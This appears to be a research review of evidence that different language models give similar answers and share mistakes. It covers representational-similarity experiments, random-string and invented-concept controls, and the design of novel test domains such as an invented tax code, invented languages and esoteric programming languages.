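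*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to requests such as "write a metaphor about time." For each request, the 50 most similar responses came from about eight different models on average. They would tend to come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive ideas. Flawed questions cannot explain this similarity, because the requests have no answer key. The paper leaves open whether the cause is pretraining data, post-training, memorization or something else.

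Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, found that models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another far more than people's do, even after controlling for other differences. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) from Wenger's group at Duke University studied how this similarity has changed by testing 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between embeddings from different companies' models.

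On a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 more varied requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each company, and the trend was downward every time. They acknowledge that they cannot account for shared training data, common training techniques or distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Each of these could have become more common since 2023. They also compared whole lists of uses, so a similar format or length might have made the models' ideas seem to converge.

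Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, investigated when this similarity arises in training. They tested four open models after each stage of post-training, sampling 50 responses to each of 100 requests. A model's responses to the same request were already very similar after the first stage, which trains it on example instructions and answers. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, made only a small difference.

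The researchers then trained a version of Llama 3.1 with no prior post-training on about 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors on other topics to teach it the format. When they asked it 100 times for a metaphor about time, it favored the image of a river. Next, they added a single training example that answered the same request by comparing time to a sandwich. The river still appeared in 48% of the responses, and the sandwich did not become common. The model needed five to seven copies of the example to learn the new image, whereas one copy was enough to strengthen an image it already favored.

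Fortier and colleagues conclude that models probably acquire these preferences in pretraining, and that post-training reveals and strengthens them. This makes shared post-training a less likely source of agreement on open-ended requests, though their experiments measure how often one model repeats itself, not how often different models agree. In a preliminary analysis, how often an image appeared in the pretraining data was not enough to predict which image the model would prefer.

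### Experiments that control the overlap

To find out whether overlap in training data causes similarity, researchers need to change the overlap and keep everything else the same. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), also from Wenger's group, did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* with a method they called dataset splitting, using models small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

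The researchers trained pairs of models on examples from one dataset and varied the share of examples the two models had in common from 0% to 100%. At 50% overlap, for example, two models trained on 1,000 cat pictures each would have 500 pictures in common. The amount of data, the task and the architecture stayed the same. For text, the researchers cut a collection into 80 equal blocks and assigned the blocks to the two models. They trained image classifiers, a model that compresses and reconstructs images, and small language models trained on either Shakespeare or simple children's stories. They repeated each comparison with ten pairs of image models or six pairs of text models.

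They then compared the models' internal representations, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. Their main measure was centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

K is a table of how similar the first model's representations are for every pair of inputs i and j, and L is the same table for the second model. Both tables are centered so that their averages are zero. CKA is close to 1 if the two models treat the same inputs as similar to each other, even if the numbers inside the networks are quite different.

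CKA rose steadily with overlap for nearly all the models, except a few that reconstructed images. It also rose when the researchers tested the models on unfamiliar material, such as pictures of digits for classifiers trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. This suggests that shared training data can make models process new material in similar ways. Some agreement on an invented tax code could therefore still come from shared data, even if the data contained nothing about the code.

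Li and colleagues also varied the overlap between the models' tasks. In one experiment, both models saw the same images of colored shapes and digits, but their labels could differ. One model might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name the shape, digit and color. In another, the models shared some image categories or text collections, and sharing more of them increased the overlap in both data and tasks.

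| What the researchers varied | Training examples | Task | Mutual information between overlap and CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 0% to 100% shared | Same | 0.360 |
| Task only | Same | Different to identical | 0.566 |
| Both together | Overlap rises with the task | Overlap rises with the data | 0.747 |

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero if they are unrelated. The values show that overlap and similarity were related, but not how much CKA increased as overlap rose. They also come from different sets of models. The task-only experiment used only one kind of image classifier, so the table does not establish that a shared task matters more than shared data.

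Even at 0% overlap, the two models learned from parts of the same collection. Two models trained on different halves of Shakespeare share no training passages but learn the same style and many of the same themes. So the experiment varied the overlap in individual items much more than the overlap in the underlying facts and patterns. The same may apply to AI companies' models trained on different web pages about the same subjects, so the experiment could understate the effect of shared content.

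*TokenPrint* (2026) compares the probabilities that larger language models assign to possible next words, and subtracts the similarity expected by default. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models in separate projects on the same published collection of text, the Pile. The excess similarity between GPT-NeoX-20B and the Pythia models averaged 0.43, about the same as among the Pythia models. A Pythia model's similarity to Qwen2.5-7B, which is outside this group, stayed between 0.05 and 0.10.

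The similarity between two Pythia models of different sizes also appeared early in training. It had reached 0.25 after 0.7% of their training, when accuracy on the study's test prompts was 2%, so the models were alike before they could have agreed by both being right. The similarity peaked at 0.43 and later fell to 0.34. This was not a controlled experiment, and models from one organization may have more in common than their training data. Models from another company, Cerebras, were also trained on the Pile but had lower similarity scores, which the paper suggests is because they divide text into different units.

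### From small models to the answers of frontier models

A journalist's summary of this research makes its results seem broader than they are. Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, writes that work from Wenger's lab showed that language models become more similar as their training data overlaps more. He does not name the study, but his description fits the one by Li and colleagues, which measured internal representations, mostly in image models. Li and colleagues caution that their models were too small to support claims about commercial systems, and that they compared only models with the same architecture.

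No later paper from the group appears to measure both training-data overlap and the similarity of answers. Patel and colleagues measured only the latter. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025), Vu, Reeves and Wenger studied the effects of training models on text written by other models, which is increasingly common on the internet. They found that this can introduce a model to ideas missing from its original data, but can also make models perform more alike on shared tasks. This bears more directly on whether shared data makes models agree, although it covers only model-written text.

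Similar representations also may not lead to similar answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used CKA to compare the internal representations of language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each network at the layer where its internal state first indicated whether its answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and only 0.274 after it. Models thus seemed to process a question in similar ways and then diverge as they produced an answer. CKA was even slightly higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

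A high CKA value can reflect the architecture or the inputs rather than anything the models learned. When Usama and Chang compared untrained networks with random settings, CKA averaged 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. This objection applies less to dataset splitting, because CKA rose with overlap while the architecture stayed the same. But a rise in CKA does not imply that models will choose the same wrong answer more often.

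There is better evidence that the training corpora of commercial models overlap. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that models from three companies had memorized largely the same passages of the same books, which according to the paper is a strong sign of common sources. So frontier models probably share a lot of training data, and they often make the same mistakes. But nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies the overlap between capable language models and measures their error agreement, probably because it would require training many large models from scratch.

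### The view that models converge because they describe the same world

Huh and colleagues proposed a more hopeful explanation for the similarity between models in 2024, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. As Usama and Chang describe it, the hypothesis holds that as models grow, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even if their architectures, training objectives and data differ. If models become alike because each is learning how the world works, their agreement could be good evidence that they are right, even though their training data overlaps.

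The hypothesis fits the finding that more accurate models are more alike. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also gives it some support. The paper compared models' predictions throughout pretraining with simple statistics, such as how often sequences of up to five words occur, and reports that different models go through the same phases even if they learn from different data. Li and colleagues' task-only experiment also fits, because Huh and colleagues argue that larger models perform more tasks and so have more tasks in common.

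Agreement on wrong answers is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If models were converging on reality, they should be most alike where they are right, but Usama and Chang found that they were more alike on problems most of them failed. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. A second measure of similarity gave the same result. Mathematics was an exception, with models more alike on the problems they solved, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a calculation right. This is only moderate evidence against the hypothesis, because untrained networks also score high on CKA. The result could also fit the hypothesis if models with similar but incomplete pictures of the world have similar gaps.

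The results from *TokenPrint* are harder to explain this way. The Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B were all trained on text about the same world, yet their outputs had little in common beyond the default level. The outputs of GPT-NeoX-20B, which was trained on the same collection as Pythia, were much closer to Pythia's. The similarity between the two Pythia models also peaked early and then declined, whereas convergence on reality should continue as models learn more. But these models are small by current standards, and the hypothesis is mainly about what happens as models grow.

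Models also leave out the same things. Kayser-Bril repeatedly asked models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for 200 dates in world history and collected over 70,000 events. The fall of Rome in 476 appeared hundreds of times, while the fall of Angkor in 1431 never appeared. Both events happened, but English-language writing probably gives far more attention to the fall of Rome. Nothing about time itself makes a river the right metaphor for it, either. On such requests, models seem to converge on what people tend to write.

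The two explanations overlap because models learn about the world mostly through human writing. Two models trained on entirely different documents could still learn the same popular misconception if it appears in both training sets.

A novel domain cannot fully separate these explanations. The rules of an invented tax code appear in neither the models' training data nor the real world, so both explanations predict that models will agree less on mistakes about them. To tell the two apart, researchers would need questions whose most common written answer is false, and models whose training data repeats that answer at different rates. If the models with more exposure to the false answer agreed on it more often, shared text would be the better explanation.

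## Tests on random strings and invented concepts, where no answer is correct

Models may agree about an invented tax code because they all read it correctly. Researchers can rule out this explanation with a negative control, a test condition with no correct answer, such as a multiple-choice question about a meaningless string of characters. If models still choose the same option more often than chance predicts, their agreement must have another cause, which could also make them agree in a novel domain whenever they have to guess.

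### A forced choice after a random string

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five post-trained, open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B from Google, two GPT-oss models from OpenAI and two Qwen models from Alibaba. They gave the models 10,000 prompts, each with a random 32-character string and an instruction to choose A, B, C or D. The options had no content beyond their letters.

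The researchers compared models in pairs using Cohen's kappa, which suits this test because the letters don't stand for anything else. Several pairs agreed more often than chance, and the highest kappa was 0.35. If the two models in that pair used each letter equally often, they gave the same answer about 51% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. With 10,000 prompts, luck is not a plausible explanation. The pattern across pairs was similar whether the models always gave their most likely answer (temperature 0) or picked their words with some randomness (temperature 1).

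In their introduction, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that shared factual knowledge can't be the only reason models agree, and the experiment supports this. In their discussion of the results, they go further and attribute the correlation to biases in the models' weights, not to shared knowledge. But training sets a model's weights, so training on similar text could give models similar biases in how they guess. The experiment also doesn't rule out that shared knowledge contributes to agreement on ordinary benchmarks, where the questions cover topics in the models' training data.

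The strings were new to the models, but the multiple-choice format was not, and some models favor or avoid certain options regardless of the question. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer to each of four positions and found that some models tended to avoid option D. Post-training can give different models the same preference. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on two-option questions and tested them on ten-option ones, where both chose A and B too often. Both spread their choices more evenly when trained on ten-option questions.

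But a fixed preference for one letter can't explain a high kappa. Suppose two models each choose B for 70% of the strings and each other letter for 10%, whatever the string. They agree 52% of the time, but their kappa is zero, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected from their letter preferences. A kappa of 0.35 therefore means that two models responded to particular strings in the same way.

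They could have done so by choosing a letter that they saw in the string. There are 94 visible characters in the standard ASCII set. If each was equally likely, the share of strings containing exactly one of the capital letters A, B, C and D, once or more, was

4 × [(91/94)³² − (90/94)³²] ≈ 42%

Two models that always chose that letter, and guessed independently on the other strings, would have a kappa of 0.42, which is higher than any value in the study. The paper's example string has none of the four capitals, but it contains a lowercase d three times and no a, b or c. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, though researchers could do so by leaving those letters out of the strings. If kappa then fell close to zero, the agreement would have little to do with how models answer real questions.

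Models have default preferences outside multiple-choice tests too. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) tested seven models with prompts that included empty text, random characters and nonsense syllables. Their output was never close to an even spread over the vocabulary, and meaningful prompts made only a small difference. But the test measures one model at a time, so it doesn't show whether different models favor the same words.

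### Naming any city or any number

Open-ended choices avoid the problem of a visible letter. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to name any item from each of 12 categories, such as cities, colors and months. Two other versions offered a reward, one for matching a partner's answer and the other for giving a different one. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times in November 2025, and ran the same three versions with 301 people in total.

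| Instruction | Two people agree | Two copies of one model agree | Two different models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Give the same answer as a partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Give a different answer from a partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Two different models gave the same answer more than twice as often as two people did when they had no reason to match. Multiple-choice habits can't explain this, but models could have learned from the same text which cities and colors people mention most. When the models were told to give different answers, agreement between different models fell to 9%, so their default answers are not fixed. Those instructions, unlike the plain request, also told the models to think thoroughly, which may explain some of the drop.

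Post-training may create some of these defaults. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that models assign to each whole number in a range when a user asks for a random one. Ansari compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. Tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15, and it led the models to avoid similar numbers. Before tuning, they chose multiples of ten about as often as other numbers. Afterwards, they almost never chose multiples of ten or the first or last number in the range.

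These shared aversions led to a shared favorite only when the range of numbers was small. Between 1 and 10, the most likely answer was 7 in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models. In the larger ranges, no number was the favorite in more than 42% of tests. A negative control with four options may therefore produce more agreement than one with a hundred, even after correcting for chance.

Preferences can differ even between models from one family. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 79% when choosing a number from 1 to 30, whereas the larger Qwen3-8B was split almost evenly between 15 and 17. When the range was 1 to 40, switching off a single neuron in Qwen3-4B raised the share of its answers that were 17 from 2% to 77%. Huang and Liu say it is still unknown how the preference arises in training.

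### Questions about invented concepts

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta in a format much more like a real exam. One model made up a concept, wrote a question about it with four options and marked one as correct. Another model, or the same model in a new session, then tried to answer. One question was which celestial event announces the return of a sage in the sacred texts of an invented religion.

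The models wrote 8,840 questions on 17 academic subjects. Half were direct questions about a made-up concept. For the other half, the context-based questions, the model first wrote a textbook paragraph about the concept and then based a question on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph. They chose the option the writer had marked correct on 54% of direct questions and 86% of context-based ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. On direct questions, the models that chose a writer's marked option most often were mostly the writer itself and others from its family. That advantage largely disappeared on context-based questions.

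These rates leave out questions that a model refused to answer. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of direct questions and 87% of context-based ones.

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether simpler ways of choosing an answer would do as well. One was to pick the option with the lowest perplexity, meaning the most likely continuation of the question according to a model. Three AI researchers also guessed the answers to 340 of the questions.

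| Way of choosing | Direct questions | Context-based questions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% |
| Longest option | Slightly above chance | Over 50% for most writing models |
| Lowest perplexity | 32% to 34% | 49% to 56% |
| Human guesses | 35% | 55% |
| Models' answers | 54% | 86% |

The order of the options can't explain the result, because the researchers shuffled the options before showing them to the answering model. When they kept the original order, the match rate rose somewhat, by up to 10 points when a model answered its own direct questions.

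No single clue explains the models' scores, but models may combine several. The three researchers who guessed at the answers noticed that the marked option sometimes repeated a term from the question, or that other options sounded too negative. Models may just be better at using such clues, especially since the researchers were not experts in most of the subjects. A context-based question can also carry over details from the paragraph it was based on. Although there are no facts about the concept, the question contains evidence about which option its writer had in mind, so the test is not a pure negative control.

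In a later, peer-reviewed version of the paper, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that the effect persisted in four GPT models after the researchers reworded the instructions or asked for step-by-step reasoning. When they removed the options, the models' free answers still somewhat resembled the original ones, as judged by GPT-4o. Requiring the models to choose an answer does matter, because when the researchers added a fifth option for concepts that don't exist, the models chose it for 59% of direct questions and 28% of context-based ones.

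Zhou and colleagues think similar pretraining data is the biggest cause. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did about as well without instruction tuning as with it, so the effect doesn't depend on post-training. Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B scored close to chance, and GPT-NeoX was trained on far less text than recent models. But older models may be poor at multiple-choice questions of any kind, so their low scores are weak evidence about training data.

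Memorization is unlikely to explain the agreement, since web searches found nothing relevant for over 90% of the invented concepts. If shared training data is the cause, it must lead models to generalize in similar ways. This would fit the experiments by Li and colleagues, in which small models with overlapping training data also processed unfamiliar material more similarly.

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Zhou and colleagues say that Qwen, Gemini and reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, still need to be tested. The 16 models in Ballestero and colleagues' study include Gemini 2.5 Pro and several reasoning models, so default agreement extends to these groups. But naming a city is much simpler than guessing the answer to an invented exam question, and newer models may match one another far less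 often on invented questions.

### Domains written by a language model

A language model can build a novel domain in minutes by inventing a tax code and writing hundreds of questions about it, but high accuracy and strong agreement on such a test would not be good evidence that the models tested had understood the rules. *Shared Imagination* used much the same procedure in its context-based half, and models chose the marked answer 86% of the time without seeing the passage.

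Choosing a writer from outside the multi-model system probably helps only a little. Zhou and colleagues used embeddings to compare the questions' meanings and found clear groups by subject but not by the model that wrote them. A longer document may make the problem worse. When a model wrote five questions in a row, other models matched its later answers more often than its earlier ones.

Models also place the correct answer in some positions more often than others. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that nearly all the models it tested made D the correct option too rarely. Suppose one model puts 30% of its correct answers at each of A, B and C and 10% at D, and a second model guesses in the same proportions. The second model will be right 28% of the time, only 3 points above chance, and shuffling the options removes this advantage. Shuffling doesn't remove clues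 in the wording, which are much stronger. On most models' context-based questions, choosing the longest option would match the marked answer more than half the time.

Researchers can measure how much the wording reveals about the answers by asking the questions without supplying the tax code. If models score 45% on four-option questions in this condition, many of the questions contain clues. It is safer to rewrite or delete every question on which models without the code agree with one another, whether or not they are right, than to delete only the questions they get right. Suppose each of 100 questions has one option that looks right to every model, and this option is correct in 45 of them. Deleting those 45 leaves only questions where the option that looks right is wrong. Models that misunderstand the code will then tend to make the same mistakes, and their error agreement will be high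 because of how the researchers chose the questions.

### Questions that do have answers

When two models tend to make the same guesses, their error agreement can be much higher even though their accuracy is unchanged. Suppose both models solve the same 900 of 1,000 four-option questions and guess on the other 100. If they guess independently and evenly, each gets 92.5% of all the questions right, and they choose the same wrong option on 33% of the questions that both get wrong. If they instead share a default answer on 35 of the 100 questions, which gives their guesses a kappa of 0.35, each still gets 92.5% right, but error agreement rises to 61%.

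The highest value for any pair, 0.35, is about the average on the HELM leaderboard in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. This doesn't show that shared guessing habits explain the HELM result, because it compares a maximum with an average, and models may react to random strings in ways they wouldn't react to real questions. Asking about an invented tax code without supplying the code would give a better estimate, since the subject and format would match the main test.

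Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether combining answers helps on questions that have correct answers. They used yes-or-no and true-or-false questions on general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, and the researchers combined the answers from one model or from all five. They tried majority voting and four other rules based on the models' stated confidence or their predictions of how models would vote.

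No rule improved accuracy consistently. On factual questions, a majority vote among GPT-oss-20B's answers was right 79.9% of the time, compared with 74.0% for its single answers, but the other four models gained little or nothing. On common-sense questions, majority voting made three of four models about 24 points less accurate. A drop this large is puzzling because it would require roughly a third or more of a model's answers to be right even on questions where its majority was wrong. Votes that close should often change when the model answers again, but the most common answer changed in only 1.5% of cases between two temperature settings. A difference in scoring may explain part of the drop.

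On 35 expert questions, the single-model majorities were right 9% to 29% of the time, while guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators rejected questions that leading models could answer, so the low scores may partly reflect this selection.

The study also found shared mistakes on open-ended questions. When more than one model failed a problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Liu's panel never unanimously gave the same wrong answer on competition problems, but a unanimous error requires more models to agree than a match does. Open-ended questions therefore don't guarantee that models will make different mistakes.

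The forecasting questions, called Predict-the-Future, come closest to a novel domain. They cover 100 events that took place after the models' training data ended and whose outcomes the researchers had checked. Single answers were right 49% to 53% of the time, depending on the model, and majority votes among one model's answers were right 45% to 54% of the time. Combining all five models' answers did no better than chance. Yet the models' answers were positively correlated, and each model's most common answer rarely changed between temperature settings.

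Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to correlated errors. But voting could fail here even with independent errors, because the models' accuracy was so close to guessing. Douven's later forecasting questions had the same problem. With only 100 questions, the margin of error is also about 10 percentage points either way, which could hide a modest gain.

The correlation between the models' answers is more informative than the failed vote. It suggests that the models had similar expectations about events they could not have read about, perhaps because they learned from the same text how often such events happen. To test whether such shared expectations make voting less useful, researchers need unfamiliar questions that models can answer better than chance, such as translation problems in an invented language.

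## Building novel domains with checkable answers

Researchers can create unfamiliar questions that still have correct answers by choosing a set of rules at random, putting the rules in the prompt and using a program to work out the answers. Published tests use related designs, including renamed facts, invented languages, rare programming languages and new games. Each design keeps something familiar, which may still cause models to agree.

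### An invented tax code, step by step

To build the invented tax code from earlier sections, researchers first list choices that a tax code might involve, with the possible settings for each. When a person's income passes a threshold, for instance, the higher rate may apply only to the part above the threshold or to the whole income. Having a child may lower the tax or raise it. A random number generator then picks one setting for each choice. If people picked the settings, they would probably favor rules that seem sensible, which models could guess from real law. Twenty choices with two settings each allow 2²⁰, or about a million, different codes, so a model is unlikely to have read a description of the one the generator picks.

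Suppose the generator produces these rules:

- A person whose income is 100 or less pays 10% of it.
- A person whose income is above 100 pays 20% of the whole income.
- Each child adds 3 to the tax.

The researchers then replace familiar names, perhaps calling the country Quorvath and its currency the orv, so that models don't associate the rules with a real place. They could also replace "tax", "income" and "child" with made-up words. Testing both versions is worthwhile because, if models share fewer mistakes without the ordinary words, those words probably led them to draw on real tax law.

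Next, a program works out the answer to each question. If a resident of Quorvath earns 150 orvs and has two children, the tax is 0.20 × 150 + 2 × 3 = 36 orvs. The program can also work out the answers that particular mistakes would produce. In many real countries, a higher rate applies only to income above the threshold, and children reduce the tax. Under those rules the resident would owe 0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × 50 − 2 × 3 = 14 orvs, so anyone who relies on ordinary knowledge may answer 14. Someone who gets only one of the two rules wrong will answer 26 or 24.

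| Answer | Income taxed at the higher rate | Effect of each child |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (correct) | All of it | Adds 3 |
| 26 | Only the part above 100 | Adds 3 |
| 24 | All of it | Subtracts 3 |
| 14 | Only the part above 100 | Subtracts 3 |

Because each wrong option corresponds to a particular mistake, researchers can see which mistake two models share when they choose the same wrong answer, and can estimate how often this would happen by chance. Suppose each model independently uses the ordinary version of each rule 20% of the time. It will answer 36 on 64% of questions, 26 and 24 on 16% each, and 14 on 4%. Two such models will choose the same wrong answer on about 41% of the questions that both get wrong, compared with 33% if errors were spread evenly. Only agreement above 41% would suggest that the models tend to misapply the same rule on the same questions.

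Random settings also let researchers measure how strongly ordinary knowledge affects the answers. In about half of the generated codes, children will reduce the tax, as they do in many real countries. If models get the child rule wrong on 20% of questions when it is unusual but only 2% when it is ordinary, most of the mistakes probably come from what the models learned in training. Reversing every familiar rule would prevent this comparison and let a model do well just by assuming the opposite of real law.

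The researchers supply the full code with every question. They also ask the questions without the code to check for clues in the wording. For the same reason, they shouldn't have an AI model write the rules or questions.

People new to the code should then answer a sample of the questions while consulting it, because the program can't detect an ambiguous rule. It applies whichever reading its programmer intended. If the code doesn't specify whether an adult son counts as a child, people will give different answers, and the researchers can reword the rule.

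The familiar questions, which come with real tax rules, should need about as many steps as the Quorvath questions, because small differences matter. Under the ordinary threshold rule, the resident's income tax takes two multiplications, one for each part of the income, while Quorvath's takes only one. If people make more errors on one set of questions, the researchers can simplify it.

Finally, the researchers keep the program that generates the codes private. A developer who had it could produce any number of practice codes, and a model trained on them would learn which rules to expect. Researchers who test a commercial model still send their questions to the company that runs it. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested models on invented languages and report that ChatGPT seemed to recall fragments of a rule weeks after they tried it. They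 think it very unlikely that such exposure affected their results, but they can't rule it out. Generating a new code for every round of testing is safer.

### What each design leaves familiar

The closest published tests to this design differ in how much they make new and in how precisely researchers can check the answers.

| Design | What is new | What stays familiar | How researchers check answers |
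|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed facts | The names in a passage | Everything else in the passage | Compare the answer with the passage |
| Invented languages | Words and grammar | The instructions and the meanings to express | Compare the output with a key or count required features |
| Rare programming languages | The code a model has to write | The problems and the methods for solving them | Run the program on test inputs |
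| New games | The rules and goals | General skills, such as learning by trial and error | See whether the player completes the game |

Renaming is the simplest design. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) started with 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could already answer and turned each answer into a short passage. They then made an imaginary version and a false version. For example, "Bigos is a stew" would become "Zorg is a stew" in the imaginary version and "Bigos is a cake" in the false one. The models had to answer from the passage alone.

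GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral were all nearly perfect on the true and imaginary passages. On the false passages, which contradict common knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored below 70 out of 100, and so did GPT-4 with one of its two prompts, because the models often gave the real-world answer or declined to answer. These passages therefore test whether a model can set aside what it knows as well as whether it can read. This is another reason not to reverse every familiar rule in an invented tax code.

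The imaginary passages were too easy for a test of agreement. The models made many more mistakes when Basmov and colleagues used hypothetical statements, such as one beginning "If Zorg were a stew". Such a statement doesn't reveal what Zorg is, so a model should report that the passage has no answer, but the models often answered anyway. These mistakes would still be hard to use, because a passage this short offers only one obvious wrong answer. Two models that both fail will nearly always give the same answer, whatever they learned in training.

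Renaming also leaves the structure of a story or a law intact. If a passage describes a world war that began when an assassin shot the archduke of Zorg, a model can still recognize the original and answer from memory.

### Languages made from rare letter pairs

In September 2026, Zimmerman and colleagues reported a test of four language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3) on invented languages. The models received descriptions of the languages but no examples of correct output. The researchers tested Qwen3 both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The languages use letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx", so a model couldn't succeed by writing whatever usually comes next. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

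One experiment checked whether models would use rare letter pairs only because they had just seen them. The researchers asked first for an ordinary English story, then an ordinary story with a list of rare pairs in the prompt, and then a story in a new language built from the listed pairs. They measured what share of the letter pairs in the output were rare.

| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, pairs listed in the prompt | Story in the new language |
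|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

These are medians, calculated after the researchers removed text that wasn't part of the story. Seeing the pairs had a small effect, and being told to use them had a very large one. Llama 3, which had no post-training, was the exception and hardly used the pairs under any instruction. So most of the models could follow a rule that goes against the usual patterns of English. But this task has no single correct answer, since countless strings of rare pairs would pass, and when two models fail it, we can't usefully say whether they gave the same wrong answer.

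In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with "-qw". When the instructions also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning, all the models chose verbs less similar to the main one. Since no particular verb is correct, researchers could use this task as a negative control by checking whether different models add the same verbs.

The translation tasks are more useful for testing agreement because they have answer keys. In one, two invented systems use the same endings for different tenses.

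| Ending | Meaning in the first system | Meaning in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| -qw | Past | Future |
| -jx | Present | Past |
| -kz | Future | Present |

To translate a past-tense verb from the first system into the second, a model has to change "-qw" to "-jx". If it copies "-qw", it moves the event into the future, because that ending marks the future in the second system. Several models could easily make this same mistake because of the prompt rather than their training data. An invented language can therefore introduce a new source of agreement even as it removes shared training data as a source. Researchers could distinguish the two by changing the endings so that copying one no longer turns the past into the future, then checking whether the models still make the same mistake.

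That task combines about 15 requirements, and every model's output was closer to the key than random strings were. A harder task has about 17 and uses numbers and punctuation instead of letters, so that the correct answer shares no characters with the prompt. Median similarity to the key, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes matched the key exactly. But Zimmerman and colleagues note that their keys are not necessarily the only correct answers, so a test of agreement would need stricter rules. Otherwise, if two models gave the same valid translation, the test could count it as a shared mistake.

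The researchers also checked how unusual the correct answers would look to a model. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often whole words in ordinary English but short pieces in unusual strings. The researchers measured how many characters each token covered in sample answers. The number-and-punctuation task had the most fragmented answer, followed by the story in the new language and the translation task with letters. Most models also scored lowest on these three tasks. The researchers call the comparison crude because it relied on sample answers, while many of the tasks allow a wide range of outputs. A search of published training collections found almost no trace of the tasks.

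Text that a tokenizer splits into many small pieces is a sign of novelty, but the splitting can also make a task harder for reasons unrelated to its rules. A model may apply a grammar correctly and still misspell words that it has to assemble from single letters. Two models with the same tokenizer might also misspell them in the same way, while a model with a different tokenizer might not. A test of agreement would be better with invented words that every participating model's tokenizer splits into a similar number of pieces. Using such words would make the text look less unusual without making the rules any less new.

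The study scores each model separately and doesn't compare the models' mistakes. It also includes no recent flagship model, so the low scores on the hardest task may not apply to current systems.

### Rare programming languages

Programming is an attractive choice for a novel domain because a computer can check a program by running it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on esoteric languages, which people usually design as experiments or puzzles rather than for practical work. A Brainfuck program uses only eight symbols to move along a row of cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a grid that the computer can move through in several directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything by combining simple functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

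The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list. Models had to solve the same problems in each language, with that language's documentation in the prompt. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5.

Most of these models' developers don't publish their training data, so Sharma and Chopra estimated how often the models had seen each language from the number of public projects tagged with it on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

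| Language | Tagged projects on GitHub | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The scores for the rare languages are the best from five prompting methods, some of which let the model see error messages and try again up to five times. No model solved any problem above the easiest level in these languages. Giving the models three solved examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points.

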